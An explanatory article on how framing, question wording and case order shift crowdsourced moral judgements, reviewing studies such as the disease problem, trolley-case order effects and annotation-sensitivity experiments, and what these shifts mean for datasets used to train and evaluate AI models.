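# Framing and anchoring effects in crowdsourced moral judgement data

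## How moral judgements are collected from crowds, and how presentation can shift them

Crowdsourced moral judgement data are records of what large numbers of people on the internet think is right or wrong in particular cases. Some of the data come from crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which pay people (crowd workers) small sums to answer questions or label items. Public voting sites collect judgements from unpaid visitors. The Moral Machine, for example, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare, and users of a Reddit forum judge one another's disputes. A moral dataset is a file of such cases, usually short texts, with the judgements people gave on them. AI developers want these datasets because they need human answers at nearly every stage of their work. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) lists initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement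 learning from human feedback and the assessment of finished models.

People's answers depend partly on how a case is presented. Psychologists and survey researchers have known this for decades, and their best-known example is a choice about who lives and who dies.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of them, 72% chose A. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22%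 chose C, although A and C both leave 200 people alive and 400 dead, and B and D are also equivalent.

On Tversky and Kahneman's account, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life affects them a little less than the one before. If the reference point is 600 deaths, every survivor is a gain. Saving 200 people is then worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. If the reference point is that nobody dies, every death is a loss. Because 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain deaths. People also give middling and high probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both preferences. Neither preference is a mistake on its own, but it is much harder to defend switching between them because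 the same outcomes are described in terms of deaths instead of survivors.

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's own conception of a problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the chooser's norms and habits. People who build datasets control the wording but not the norms or habits, so a simpler definition suits them better. A frame is one of the possible ways to present the same facts of a case, and a framing effect is a difference in judgement caused by the frame rather than the facts. The disease problem is an example of valence framing, which describes the same outcome positively (lives saved) or negatively (lives lost).

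The effect is real, but it is likely to be smaller than 50 percentage points. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) reports that when 36 teams repeated the experiment for the Many Labs replication project, they found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size. Gaines ran his own version on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, replacing the imaginary disease with the coronavirus, and found a gap of only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. His result was unusually small compared with eleven others from that year, most of which were at least as large as the Many Labs figure, though none was as large as the original.

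### Same facts or different facts

All this assumes that the two wordings state the same facts, which the psychologist David Mandel has doubted. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean *at least* 400. On that reading, programme A is better than programme C, and it is sensible to like A and dislike C. When Mandel added the word "exactly" to both versions, the gap in choices shrank from 32 points to 16, but he had only about 38 people in each group, so a drop of that size could easily have been luck. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated his procedure on Mechanical Turk with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. A colleague of theirs, who runs the experiment with that word in class every year, had seen 63% against 25% among his latest 250 students. Loose reading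 of the numbers may account for a little of the effect, but not most of it.

Other pairs of versions plainly differ in their facts. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) excluded any published experiment that changed the case itself, for instance by putting 15 workers on the trolley track instead of 5. Someone who answers those two cases differently is responding to ten more deaths, as a moral judge should.

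Suppose two versions of a story describe a woman walking out of her brother's wedding, but only one mentions that he had insulted her at dinner. Readers of the two versions are judging different cases, and their disagreement is evidence about how much they think an insult excuses. Now suppose both versions include the insult, but one opens with it and the other leaves it until the last line. Only the emphasis differs, so a difference in verdicts is a framing effect, even if some readers reasonably take the opening as a hint about what matters. People who write about their own lives usually omit some facts and stress others, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much of a verdict came from the framing.

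### From scenario to dataset

Suppose a crowd worker sees the disease problem as item 30 in a batch of 50. Eckman and colleagues borrow a model from survey research of how people answer questions: they understand the question, search memory for relevant information, form an answer, and fit it to the choices offered. People skip or hurry these steps when they are tired or bored. Presentation can affect the answer at each step.

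People first read the scenario, which can describe outcomes as lives saved or lives lost, and then the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked which programme people would favour. Asking "Would it be wrong to adopt programme C?" might draw a different answer from the same person about the same scenario. In surveys, asking whether the government should *forbid* cigarette advertisements gets different results from asking whether it should *allow* them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) use this old example to introduce their experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity*.

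The worker must then choose from the answers offered. The disease problem has only two, so she cannot call the programmes equally good or decline to choose. Adding a "don't know" option may change little. Eckman and colleagues describe one experiment in which fewer than 3% of the labellers who had the option used it, and the overall spread of labels stayed the same. The layout of the questions can have a larger effect. Kern and colleagues had 917 Prolific workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each worker to one of five versions of the task. Workers marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on the same screen, and 33.5% when they labelled all their tweets for hate speech before going back to label them for offensive language. The tweets and definitions were the same in every version. Labelling a tweet as hateful is much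 closer to making a moral judgement than identifying an object in a photograph is, though it is not quite the same.

A worker's answer can also depend on what else she has seen by the time she gives it. Eckman and colleagues stress that people often have no settled opinion and form one only when asked, from whatever is at hand. In crowd work, three sorts of material are commonly available.

- An order effect is a difference in judgement that comes from the position of a case, question or piece of information in a sequence. If item 29 was about a plague that would kill six million, 600 deaths may look like a minor matter (a contrast effect). Judgements can also drift towards what came before, as when one crooked politician makes the others seem less honest.
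- An anchor is a number, label or answer that a person sees before judging and towards which the judgement then moves. Some labelling tools show a suggested label and ask the worker to correct it if it is wrong, which saves time but lets errors through when workers trust the suggestion too much.
- A social cue is information about how other people have judged the same case, such as a running tally of votes. Paid workers seldom see one, whereas visitors to a voting site often can.

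When the worker clicks, her judgement is recorded as the item's label in the dataset. The label does not record whether she agonised or answered without hesitation. The organisers then combine the labels on each item, often by majority vote, so a shift in percentages can reverse the recorded answer. With Tversky and Kahneman's students, a majority vote would make the certain programme the correct answer under one wording and the gamble the correct answer under the other.

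Developers may train a model on the finished dataset or score a model against its combined labels, which are then called reference labels or, often, "ground truth". Unless the organisers documented the screens, the order of items and any suggested answers, developers cannot tell which frame produced a label. Kern and colleagues trained language models separately on the labels from each of their five versions, and the models differed in their accuracy and in their predictions for tweets outside their training data. The researchers use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of the collection method on the labels and on the models trained on them.

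### Noise and shared shifts

A simple sum keeps the ingredients of a label apart:

recorded judgement = the person's judgement + shift from presentation + noise

This sum adapts a standard model of measurement error, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies to labelling. In the paper's basic version, a label is the item's true value plus an error with three parts: the difficulty of the item, the labeller's lasting habits, and passing lapses, such as those caused by tiredness or distraction. For subjective tasks, the model lets the true value differ between labellers, which is surely necessary for moral cases. It has no separate term for a presentation that all labellers share, so the sum's middle term adds one. With yes-or-no answers, the sum describes the labeller's underlying leaning rather than the answer, so a push that changes an undecided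 person's answer will not change a convinced person's.

Random mistakes, such as misreading the question or hitting the wrong button, roughly cancel over many people. The typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If opinion on a case divides evenly, a random sample of 100 people will typically miss the true percentage by about 5 points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. A shift that everyone shares does not shrink as the sample grows. If the wording moves the result by 5 points, it does so in both samples. In the smaller sample the shift is hard to distinguish from random error, but in the larger one it is ten times the typical error and looks like a solid finding about what people believe.

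If Tversky and Kahneman had used only the lives-saved wording and surveyed 15,200 students instead of 152, they would probably have found something close to 72% again. The margin of error would have been about 0.7 points instead of about 7, but they would not have discovered that only 22% chose the equivalent option when the outcomes were described as deaths.

The labelled tweets show the same thing with real data. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the labels from the five versions of the task and compared the spread between versions with the spread expected from sampling 3,000 tweets. Differences in design made the variance of the estimated share of offensive or hateful tweets 13 to 15 times as large as sampling alone would. Labelling more tweets under one version would have reduced the sampling error but provided no information about the other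 four. Using language models instead would not avoid the problem, since in the same study their labels varied more between task designs than the human labels did.

Organisers can turn part of a shared shift into noise by randomly varying the presentation. Eckman and colleagues recommend this for the order of items, but caution that order effects remain and only stop shifting everyone's answers in the same direction. An average over many orders or wordings is still an average of shifted answers.

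To measure a shift, an experimenter needs at least two presentations of the same case. In a between-subjects design, such as the disease problem, each participant sees only one frame and the experimenter compares the groups. This gives the net shift but not how many people would change their answer. If 72% choose an option under one wording and 22% choose it under the other, anywhere from 50% to 94% of people might answer differently under the other wording. In a within-subject design, each participant sees all the frames, so the experimenter can see who changes their answer. But participants may notice that the versions are equivalent and repeat their first answer to stay consistent.

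Cohen's d puts shifts from different experiments on one scale by dividing the difference between two group means by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate. The original disease problem has a d of about 1.2 if the certain programme is scored as 1 and the gamble as 0. McDonald and colleagues found a much smaller average of 0.50 across between-subjects studies of valence framing in moral cases, and this fell to 0.22 once they adjusted for unpublished weak results. Their average was practically the same online as in person, so there is little reason to think that crowd workers are unaffected.

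None of these designs isolates the first term of the sum, the person's own judgement. In the disease problem, support for the certain programme differs by 50 percentage points between the two wordings, but this does not show whether the lives-saved wording raised support, the lives-lost wording lowered it, or both. A version that mentions both deaths and survivors cannot be assumed to be neutral. When Gaines included one in his survey, a larger share of respondents chose the certain option than under either of the other wordings.

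## Wording: the same facts described differently

Many moral cases depend on an outcome, and most outcomes can be described positively or negatively. To measure how much the choice of description matters on average, McDonald and colleagues started with 3,613 articles and kept 109, which report 146 experiments on 49,564 participants. Every experiment they kept had the same expected outcome in both versions and concerned something they counted as moral. Their broad list of moral topics includes killing, theft, price gouging, disobeying one's parents and cannibalism. They counted choosing a treatment for somebody else as a moral judgement, but not choosing one for oneself.

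In between-subjects experiments the average d was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. In within-subject experiments, which only 19 of the articles used, it was 0.67 (0.45 to 0.89). This does not mean that wording sways people more when they see both versions, because the two figures are on different scales. The between-subjects d divides by the ordinary spread of people's answers, whereas the within-subject d divides the average change in a person's answer by the spread of those changes. People who judge harshly under one wording tend to judge harshly under the other too, so the changes often vary less than the answers do, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger d. If the answers are equally spread under both wordings and have a correlation of r, the conversion is

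within-subject d = between-subjects d ÷ √(2(1 − r))

If a wording raises ratings by 1 point on a nine-point scale and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the between-subjects d is 0.50. If each person rates both wordings and the two ratings correlate at 0.72, the changes have a standard deviation of about 1.5, and the within-subject d is 0.67. The same one-point shift could therefore produce both averages that McDonald and colleagues found.

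The effects varied widely around the average of 0.50. McDonald and colleagues estimated that the true between-subjects effects had a variance of 0.10, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly 95% of them lie between −0.1 and 1.1, so wording makes no difference in some cases and moves judgements by a full standard deviation in others. Subtracting 0.50 from every label in a dataset would therefore not correct for wording.

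McDonald and colleagues compared different kinds of between-subjects experiment to find out where the variation came from. In the table, p is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two kinds had the same average effect.

| Comparison | Average d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake / no lives at stake | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.154 |
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.018 |
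| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.940 |
| Students / non-students | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.467 |
| In person / online | 0.499 / 0.503 | 0.963 |

The last row, which matters most for crowdsourced data, rests on 202 results from in-person studies and only 31 from online ones.

Most of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario used the original disease problem (116) or a modified version with a different catastrophe or number of lives (91). Only 36 came from other stories. A rough calculation from the averages in the table, ignoring how the statistical model weighted the studies, gives those 36 an average effect of around 0.3. Most items in a moral dataset look nothing like a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with 600 lives, so this lower figure may be the better guide to them.

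### Correcting for studies nobody published

Journals prefer striking results, and researchers often leave weak ones unpublished, so the average effect in published studies will be too high. McDonald and colleagues looked for signs of this with a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot. The horizontal axis shows effect size and the vertical axis shows standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies are imprecise, so their dots should scatter widely at the bottom, while large studies bunch together near the top. If no studies are missing, the dots form a symmetrical funnel around the average.

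The bottom left of this plot was nearly empty because few small studies had reported small effects. Many dots also lay along the line where p equals 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals rejected non-significant results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until their results became significant.

Egger's test measures the lopsidedness. It divides each effect by its standard error, plots the result against the study's precision (1 divided by the standard error) and fits a straight line. Without bias, the line should pass close to zero where precision is zero. Here it crossed at 2.97, far more than chance would explain. An intercept of 2.97 means that the expected effect rises by about 0.3 for every extra 0.1 of standard error. A two-group experiment with 400 people has a standard error of roughly 0.1, and one with 100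 people has roughly 0.2. On this estimate, we would expect the smaller experiment to produce a d about 0.3 higher for the same effect.

McDonald and colleagues then used trim-and-fill to estimate the average with the missing studies included. This procedure removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, and finds the centre of those that remain. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an imaginary mirror image of each across that centre, and averages the whole set. It added 93 imaginary results, and the average fell from 0.50 to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28).

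This correction is probably too severe. Reflecting a small study with a d of 1.0 around a centre of 0.22 produces one with a d of −0.56, in which the framing had the opposite effect. By simple arithmetic, the 93 added studies would need an average d of about −0.5 to lower the overall average as much as they did. Researchers are unlikely to have hidden dozens of experiments in which people became much more cautious when they read about deaths. Trim-and-fill also assumes that missing studies are the only reason for a lopsided funnel. If small studies tended to use stronger wordings, their effects would be larger for a legitimate reason, and the procedure would wrongly cancel them out.

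A replication across many laboratories avoids this problem because every sample goes into the average, whatever its result. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, reports the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 well-known experiments in this way with 6,344 people in all. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory made little difference. For the disease problem, the effect was at least 53% of the original, which corresponds to a d of about 0.6, nearly three times the corrected average.

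Wording has a large, reliable effect in the disease problem, but its effect in other moral stories is smaller and much less certain. Even a d of 0.22 matters in a dataset of yes-or-no labels. On a case that divides people evenly, it would shift support by about 11 percentage points, for example from 45% to 56%. A d of 0.50 would shift it by about 24 points.

### Killing one or saving five

The best-known example outside the disease problem uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) asked people how strongly they agreed with throwing the switch, on a scale from −5 to +5 with no zero. Everyone read the same account of who stood on which track. Throwing the switch was then described as resulting in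 the death of the one person on the side track in the "kill" version, and in the five people on the main track being saved in the "save" version.

The average was −0.78 with the kill wording and +0.65 with the save wording. The 1.43-point gap is modest on a scale of that length, but the average shifted from mild disagreement to mild agreement. Petrinovich and O'Neill cautioned that wording and order effects in their experiments were not always large and did not always appear.

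The kill and save wordings use different verbs, and they also draw attention to different people. The kill wording puts the one victim next to the act of throwing the switch, and the save wording puts the five people saved there, although readers of either version know about all six. An annotation team could easily shift attention in the same way by accident when it shortens a long story to a one-line question such as "Was he wrong to let the man drown?"

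These experiments may also not measure moral judgement. Petrinovich and O'Neill asked participants what they would do, and the disease problem asks which programme people favour. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, left both out of her survey of the evidence for this reason. A person may think an act permissible and still be unwilling to do it. She also suspects that general questions about choices and preferences produce larger framing effects than questions about right and wrong. McDonald and colleagues had a similar rule against studies that asked only for a choice, yet nearly half of their results came from the original disease problem. If Demaree-Cotton is right, their average overstates how much framing would change a label such as "morally wrong". It may be more accurate for a voting site that asks visitors to pick an outcome, as the Moral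 Machine did.

One way to control the wording is to make it the same in every dilemma. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas that psychologists had used for years, some of which spoke of killing and others of saving. In one, a rescue helicopter will crash unless it loses weight. The old question was whether it was appropriate to kill an injured patient to save everyone else on board. The new version mentions both killing and saving in the story, and the question is about *throwing* the patient out to *keep* the others in the air. All the revised dilemmas follow this pattern. The researchers also cut details that changed the facts, such as a hint that the foreman whom the reader might sacrifice had neglected safety at his nuclear plant.

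Standard wording makes the dilemmas easier to compare because any influence it has applies to all of them, but it does not remove that influence. Stating every consequence can also shift answers, as it did in Gaines's survey. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes how Petko Kusev's team rewrote classic dilemmas so that both the scenario and the question gave all the consequences of every possible action. Participants became more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

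Hiring better-educated annotators is unlikely to help much either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers and found that framing effects were no smaller among those with expertise on the issues tested.

### "Wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy"

Studies also differ in how they word the question that follows the scenario. Some researchers ask whether an act is wrong, others whether it is appropriate, permissible or deserving of blame, and they often compare their results as if the words were synonyms. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested whether the words are interchangeable. They recruited 845 people on Mechanical Turk for $3 each and kept 740, after excluding 97 who gave up early, seven who seemed to be clicking the first answer throughout, and one who was under 18.

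Each worker read 15 short stories and rated agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" on a scale from 1 to 9. The stories included trolley problems, lies, drunk driving, incest and sloppy eating. O'Hara and colleagues randomly gave each worker one of four adjectives, which stayed the same for all 15 stories, and for half the workers they put "morally" in front of it. These were the average ratings, where a higher number means stronger condemnation:

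| Adjective | All 15 stories | Victimless taboos | Disgusting eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 5.81 | 6.17 | 4.00 |
| inappropriate | 5.80 | 6.31 | 4.10 |
| forbidden | 5.59 | 6.17 | 3.41 |
| blameworthy | 5.45 | 5.60 | 3.42 |

The largest gap in the first column is 0.36 of a point. Workers' ratings of a single story usually had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, so the gap corresponds to a d of about 0.15. The choice of adjective explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and including "morally" explained less than 1%. O'Hara and colleagues found no reliable effect of wording for lies, drunk driving, or the pair of stories about a stolen wallet and public sex.

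The differences were clearer for acts that break a taboo without obviously hurting anyone. Workers were less ready to call incest or cannibalism blameworthy than wrong. Adding "morally" had its largest effect on ratings of disgusting eating, where it lowered the average from 4.09 to 3.37. That makes sense, since plenty of people would call such eating wrong without thinking it a moral failing.

O'Hara and colleagues were reassured that these effects changed the strength of the average judgement without moving it across the midpoint of the scale. This holds for each group of stories but not for every individual story. Among workers who did not see "morally", the average for cannibalism was above the midpoint of 5 for "wrong" and below it for "blameworthy" in both orders of presentation (5.79 and 4.71 in one, 5.09 and 4.24 in the other). A dataset that recorded only which side of the midpoint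 the average fell on would therefore show cannibalism as condemned under the first adjective but not the second. The difference could be chance, since each average came from only about 46 workers and the comparison is one of many in the data, but a small shift would matter in a borderline case like this.

These results mostly support treating "wrong", "inappropriate" and "unacceptable" as a single label in a dataset. "Wrong" and "inappropriate" were practically interchangeable, even for disgusting acts. O'Hara and colleagues did not test "unacceptable", but thought it unlikely that people would treat four moral terms alike and a fifth very differently.

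Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, did include it. They were not persuaded by the earlier study, partly because they thought its small effect still counted, and partly because it always presented its groups of stories in the same order. They had 660 Mechanical Turk workers judge dilemmas in which someone commits a smaller wrong to prevent a greater harm. Each worker answered six questions: whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the person *should* do it, and whether it was the *best action*. Each also saw three versions of the same dilemma, in which the act was legal, carried a four-year jail sentence, or had no stated legal status.

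Adding a jail sentence changes the facts, so a harsher judgement in that version is not a framing effect. The relevant comparison is how much legal status affected ratings for each word. It explained 3.1% of the variation in ratings of "impermissible", compared with 1.5% for "wrong" and 1.8% for "unacceptable". By this measure, "wrong" and "unacceptable" are similar and "impermissible" differs from both, probably because some people interpret it as a question about rules. The evidence is not strong, because the difference between the words was no longer significant when Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal reran the analysis with dilemmas instead of people as the unit. The difference may therefore depend on the particular dilemmas they chose.

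### Questions that only look equivalent

More importantly, participants in the same experiment judged the act more harshly when asked the "should" and "best action" questions than when asked any of the other four. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that people did not want to look cold and calculating by recommending a sacrifice. A simpler explanation is that the questions have different meanings. An act can be acceptable without being the best one available, and someone who does not say "she should do it" has not said that it would be wrong.

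Two wordings can get very different answers when their meanings differ greatly. Demaree-Cotton tabulates an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello in which 94% of those who judged the trolley switch case first called turning the trolley morally acceptable, but only 34% called it morally obligatory. Recording "not obligatory" as disapproval would turn this near-unanimous acceptance into a majority against. Logically, anything a person should do is also permissible, but answers don't always follow that logic. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite an experiment by Gold, Pulford and Colman in which more people thought that someone should divert the trolley than thought it permissible to do so. Perhaps some of them took "permissible" to mean "legal".

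Blame differs from wrongness in a similar way. O'Hara and colleagues mention an experiment by Fiery Cushman in which people judged a harmless act to be more wrong than blameworthy if the person had meant to do harm and expected to succeed. For example, a would-be poisoner might pick up the sugar by mistake. If a dataset mixed ratings of wrongness with ratings of blame, annotators would appear to disagree about the poisoner even though they might agree on both questions.

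Asking how right an act is can produce different results from asking how wrong it is. Douglas Navarick, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, gave people five dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and asked them to rate on separate scales how morally right and how morally wrong the killing would be. He varied who would benefit (strangers, cousins or the participant's own children) and who would die (a firefighter or a bank robber). Changing the beneficiaries affected ratings of "right" more than ratings of "wrong", while changing the victim affected ratings of "wrong" more.

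Navarick proposes that asking how right an act is makes people think about those it helps, while asking how wrong it is makes them think about those it hurts. The kill and save wordings may work in much the same way, by drawing attention to the victim or to the beneficiaries. Dataset builders therefore cannot safely turn a "how wrong" score into a "how right" score by reversing the scale. A model trained on the "right" ratings would learn to give considerable weight to whose children are in danger, while one trained on the "wrong" ratings would learn to give more weight to whether the victim is a criminal.

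Even when the moral term stays the same, the form of the task can change the results. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people and found three kinds of reversal, in which the act that people judged worse under one method was judged better under another, equally legitimate one. Economists have long known of similar reversals among shoppers, who may prefer one product when they see each one alone and the other when they see the two side by side. Two teams could therefore get opposite rankings of the same two acts if one asked for ratings and the other asked for a direct comparison.

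## Order: earlier cases and questions as points of comparison

People who rate cases one at a time still compare them, because they remember the ones they have just read. Most experiments on this use two versions of the trolley problem, and in both, saving five people means killing one. In the switch case, someone can save the five by diverting the trolley. In the footbridge case, the only way to save them is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of throwing the switch but disapprove of pushing the man.

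Everyone in the experiment judges both cases, half starting with the switch and half with the footbridge. The experimenter then compares the ratings each case received when it came first with those it received when it came second. Ratings of the switch case change a lot with order, while ratings of the footbridge case hardly change. If people simply moved their second answer towards their first, the ratings of both cases would change.

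Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy. Half the participants saw a case in which pulling a lever drops the victim into the trolley's path, instead of the footbridge case. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, ran their experiment online with 172 people, who were paid 50 pence each. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, had 50 people in a laboratory judge a series of five cases that changed step by step from the footbridge to the switch or the other way round.

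| Experiment | Scale | Switch case, first / later | Footbridge case, first / later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and Cushman | 1 = good, 7 = bad | 3.2 / 4.2 | 5.5 / 5.2 |
| Wiegmann and Waldmann | 1 = don't do it, 6 = do it | 4.40 / 3.51 | 2.40 / 2.45 |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | 1 = don't do it, 6 = do it | 4.08 / 2.68 | 2.16 / 2.16 |

In all three experiments, people judged throwing the switch more harshly if they had already judged the footbridge case or its lever version. The academics' ratings of the switch case shifted by d = 0.62, and the online participants' shift works out to about the same. In the laboratory experiment, 32% of participants rejected throwing the switch when that case came first, and 68% when it came last.

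The effect is sometimes smaller. Wiegmann and colleagues report that in the experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 78% of those who had judged the footbridge case first still accepted throwing the switch, compared with 94% of the others. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which ratings of the switch case shifted by only half a point on a seven-point scale. They are right that such a shift is unlikely to overturn a firm conviction, but it could change the outcome of a closely divided case.

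Wiegmann and colleagues asked 100 other students to judge one case each. The switch case averaged 4.45 and the footbridge 1.95, close to the averages from people who judged the switch first. Starting with the footbridge therefore shifted people's judgements of the switch case away from what they would have said had they seen it alone.

The order of the cases affected philosophers at least as much as other academics, even though many of them had known these two cases for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half their participants wait 15 seconds before each answer and asked them to consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long, but the order effect was no smaller. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. The increase was larger than among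 other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

Order may also affect which general principles people endorse, but the evidence conflicts. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case first went on to endorse this doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the footbridge case first. When they repeated the experiment for the 2015 paper, the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference.

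### Why one case moves and the other stays put

Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the asymmetry by how each act causes its results. Diverting the trolley saves the people on the main track whether or not anyone is standing on the side track. A reader can therefore think of throwing the switch as saving people, with a death as a side effect, or as killing someone. On the footbridge, the man's death stops the trolley, so a reader cannot think about the rescue without thinking about the killing. Someone who has just judged the footbridge case has killing in mind and sees the switch case that way too. Someone who judges the switch case first still cannot see the footbridge case as a rescue with a death as a side effect. Petrinovich and O'Neill's kill and save wordings may shift attention in a similar way, though through the wording of a case rather than the case before it.

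This explanation predicts that the asymmetry will also appear in stories without trolleys. Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote pairs of stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas. In one story of each pair, the death was a side effect of the rescue, and in the other it was the means. Approval of the side-effect stories fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when they followed a means story, while approval of the means stories barely changed (2.60 and 2.69). The drop appeared even when the two stories had different settings.

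When the researchers raised the number of people saved to 1,000, approval of pushing the man rose to near the middle of the scale, where it had plenty of room to shift. It still did not depend on the order of the cases, although judgements of the switch case did. This counts against the simpler explanation that people are surer about the footbridge and so have less room to change their minds.

Order effects are more complicated in legal cases. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants in total. In one, participants recruited through Prolific acted as a judge deciding whether to let a hospital patient end his life on the premises so that his organs could save two others. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% of those who saw this case first granted the request, compared with 39% of those who had first judged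 an otherwise identical patient with depression. The depression request had little support whichever case came first. So far, this pattern looks like the trolley results.

The next pair of cases showed the opposite effect. Three starving sailors are adrift in a lifeboat. In the harsher version, the captain and the mate kill and eat the apprentice while he sleeps. In the milder version, all three agree to draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. People who judged the apprentice case first rated the reasonableness of the killers' defence at 51.5 out of 100, compared with 36.2 among people who had already judged the captain case. Judging the milder case first made the harsher one look worse, but the order hardly affected ratings of the captain case. When Troop and Lagnado repeated the experiment with new participants, the conviction rate in the apprentice case was 71% when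 it came first and 92% when it followed the captain case.

Judging a case in which the sailors drew lots affected verdicts, but hearing about drawing lots did not reliably do so. When a prosecutor's speech mentioned that option, 75% convicted, compared with 71% without the mention. A livelier speech about a real shipwreck whose survivors drew lots also made little difference (68% against 63%). The captain case therefore seems to do more than alert people to a fairer option. Troop and Lagnado conclude that no current theory reliably predicts when these effects will occur. A dataset builder therefore cannot assume that a harsh case always shifts judgements of the next one in the same direction.

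### Order within a case, and the order of questions

Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, varied the order of facts within a single case. They gave 37 students 64 short stories about everyday accidents and bad behaviour. In one, Steve puts a box of tins on a shelf above Nathan. He believes either that the shelf will hold or that it will break, and it either holds or breaks. Students read about Steve's belief before the outcome half the time and after it the other half. They then gave him between 0 and 6 "punishment tokens".

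Information that came last counted for slightly more. When Steve expected the shelf to break but it held, he received 3.31 tokens if the story ended with his belief and 3.02 if it ended with Nathan unhurt. When he meant no harm but the shelf broke, he received 1.50 tokens if the story ended with the injury and 1.32 if it ended with his innocent belief, though this difference narrowly missed significance. Order made no clear difference when intention and outcome were both harmful or both harmless. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the study had only 37 students, nearly all of them women. In most of the research on trial evidence that Troop and Lagnado review, later evidence also counted for more, although in some studies the first evidence did. The insult in the story of the woman who walks out of her brother's wedding therefore probably counts for a little more if it comes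 in the last line.

Changing the order of the questions had a larger effect. In a second experiment, Leloup and colleagues had 62 students rate 32 of the stories for how wrong the act was and the other 32 for how much punishment it deserved. For harm done by accident, the average punishment rating was 2.36 among students who rated punishment first and 1.59 among those who rated wrongness first. The order did not reliably change the wrongness ratings.

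The researchers argue that judgements of wrongness depend mostly on what a person meant to do, whereas judgements of punishment depend on both intention and outcome. Students who had first considered wrongness kept giving weight to intention when they judged punishment. Intention accounted for 54% of the variation in punishment ratings when that question came first and 74% when it came second, while the share for outcome fell from 21% to 9%. A project that collects several moral ratings for each item could therefore get different punishment scores by moving the wrongness question, even if every screen looked the same.

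### How a run of cases resets the scale

Someone who has to rate a lie from 1 to 7 needs some idea of what a 1 and a 7 look like. Instructions seldom say, so people work it out from the other lies they see. The psychologist Allen Parducci (1965) described how they do this in *Category Judgment*. According to his range-frequency theory, a rating is a compromise between two ways of placing a case among the others:

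rating = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

The range value is the case's position between the mildest case in the set (0) and the worst (1). The frequency value is the share of the other cases that are milder. It affects the rating because people like to spread their answers over the whole scale. The weight w is often close to a half.

Suppose we could measure the seriousness of lies from 0 to 100, and padding an expenses claim scored 40. A worker sees it in a batch of five lies that score 0, 10, 20, 40 and 100. This lie is 40% of the way from the mildest to the worst, so its range value is 0.4. Three of the other four lies are milder, so its frequency value is 0.75. With w = 0.5, the rating is the average of the two values, 0.575, which is 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

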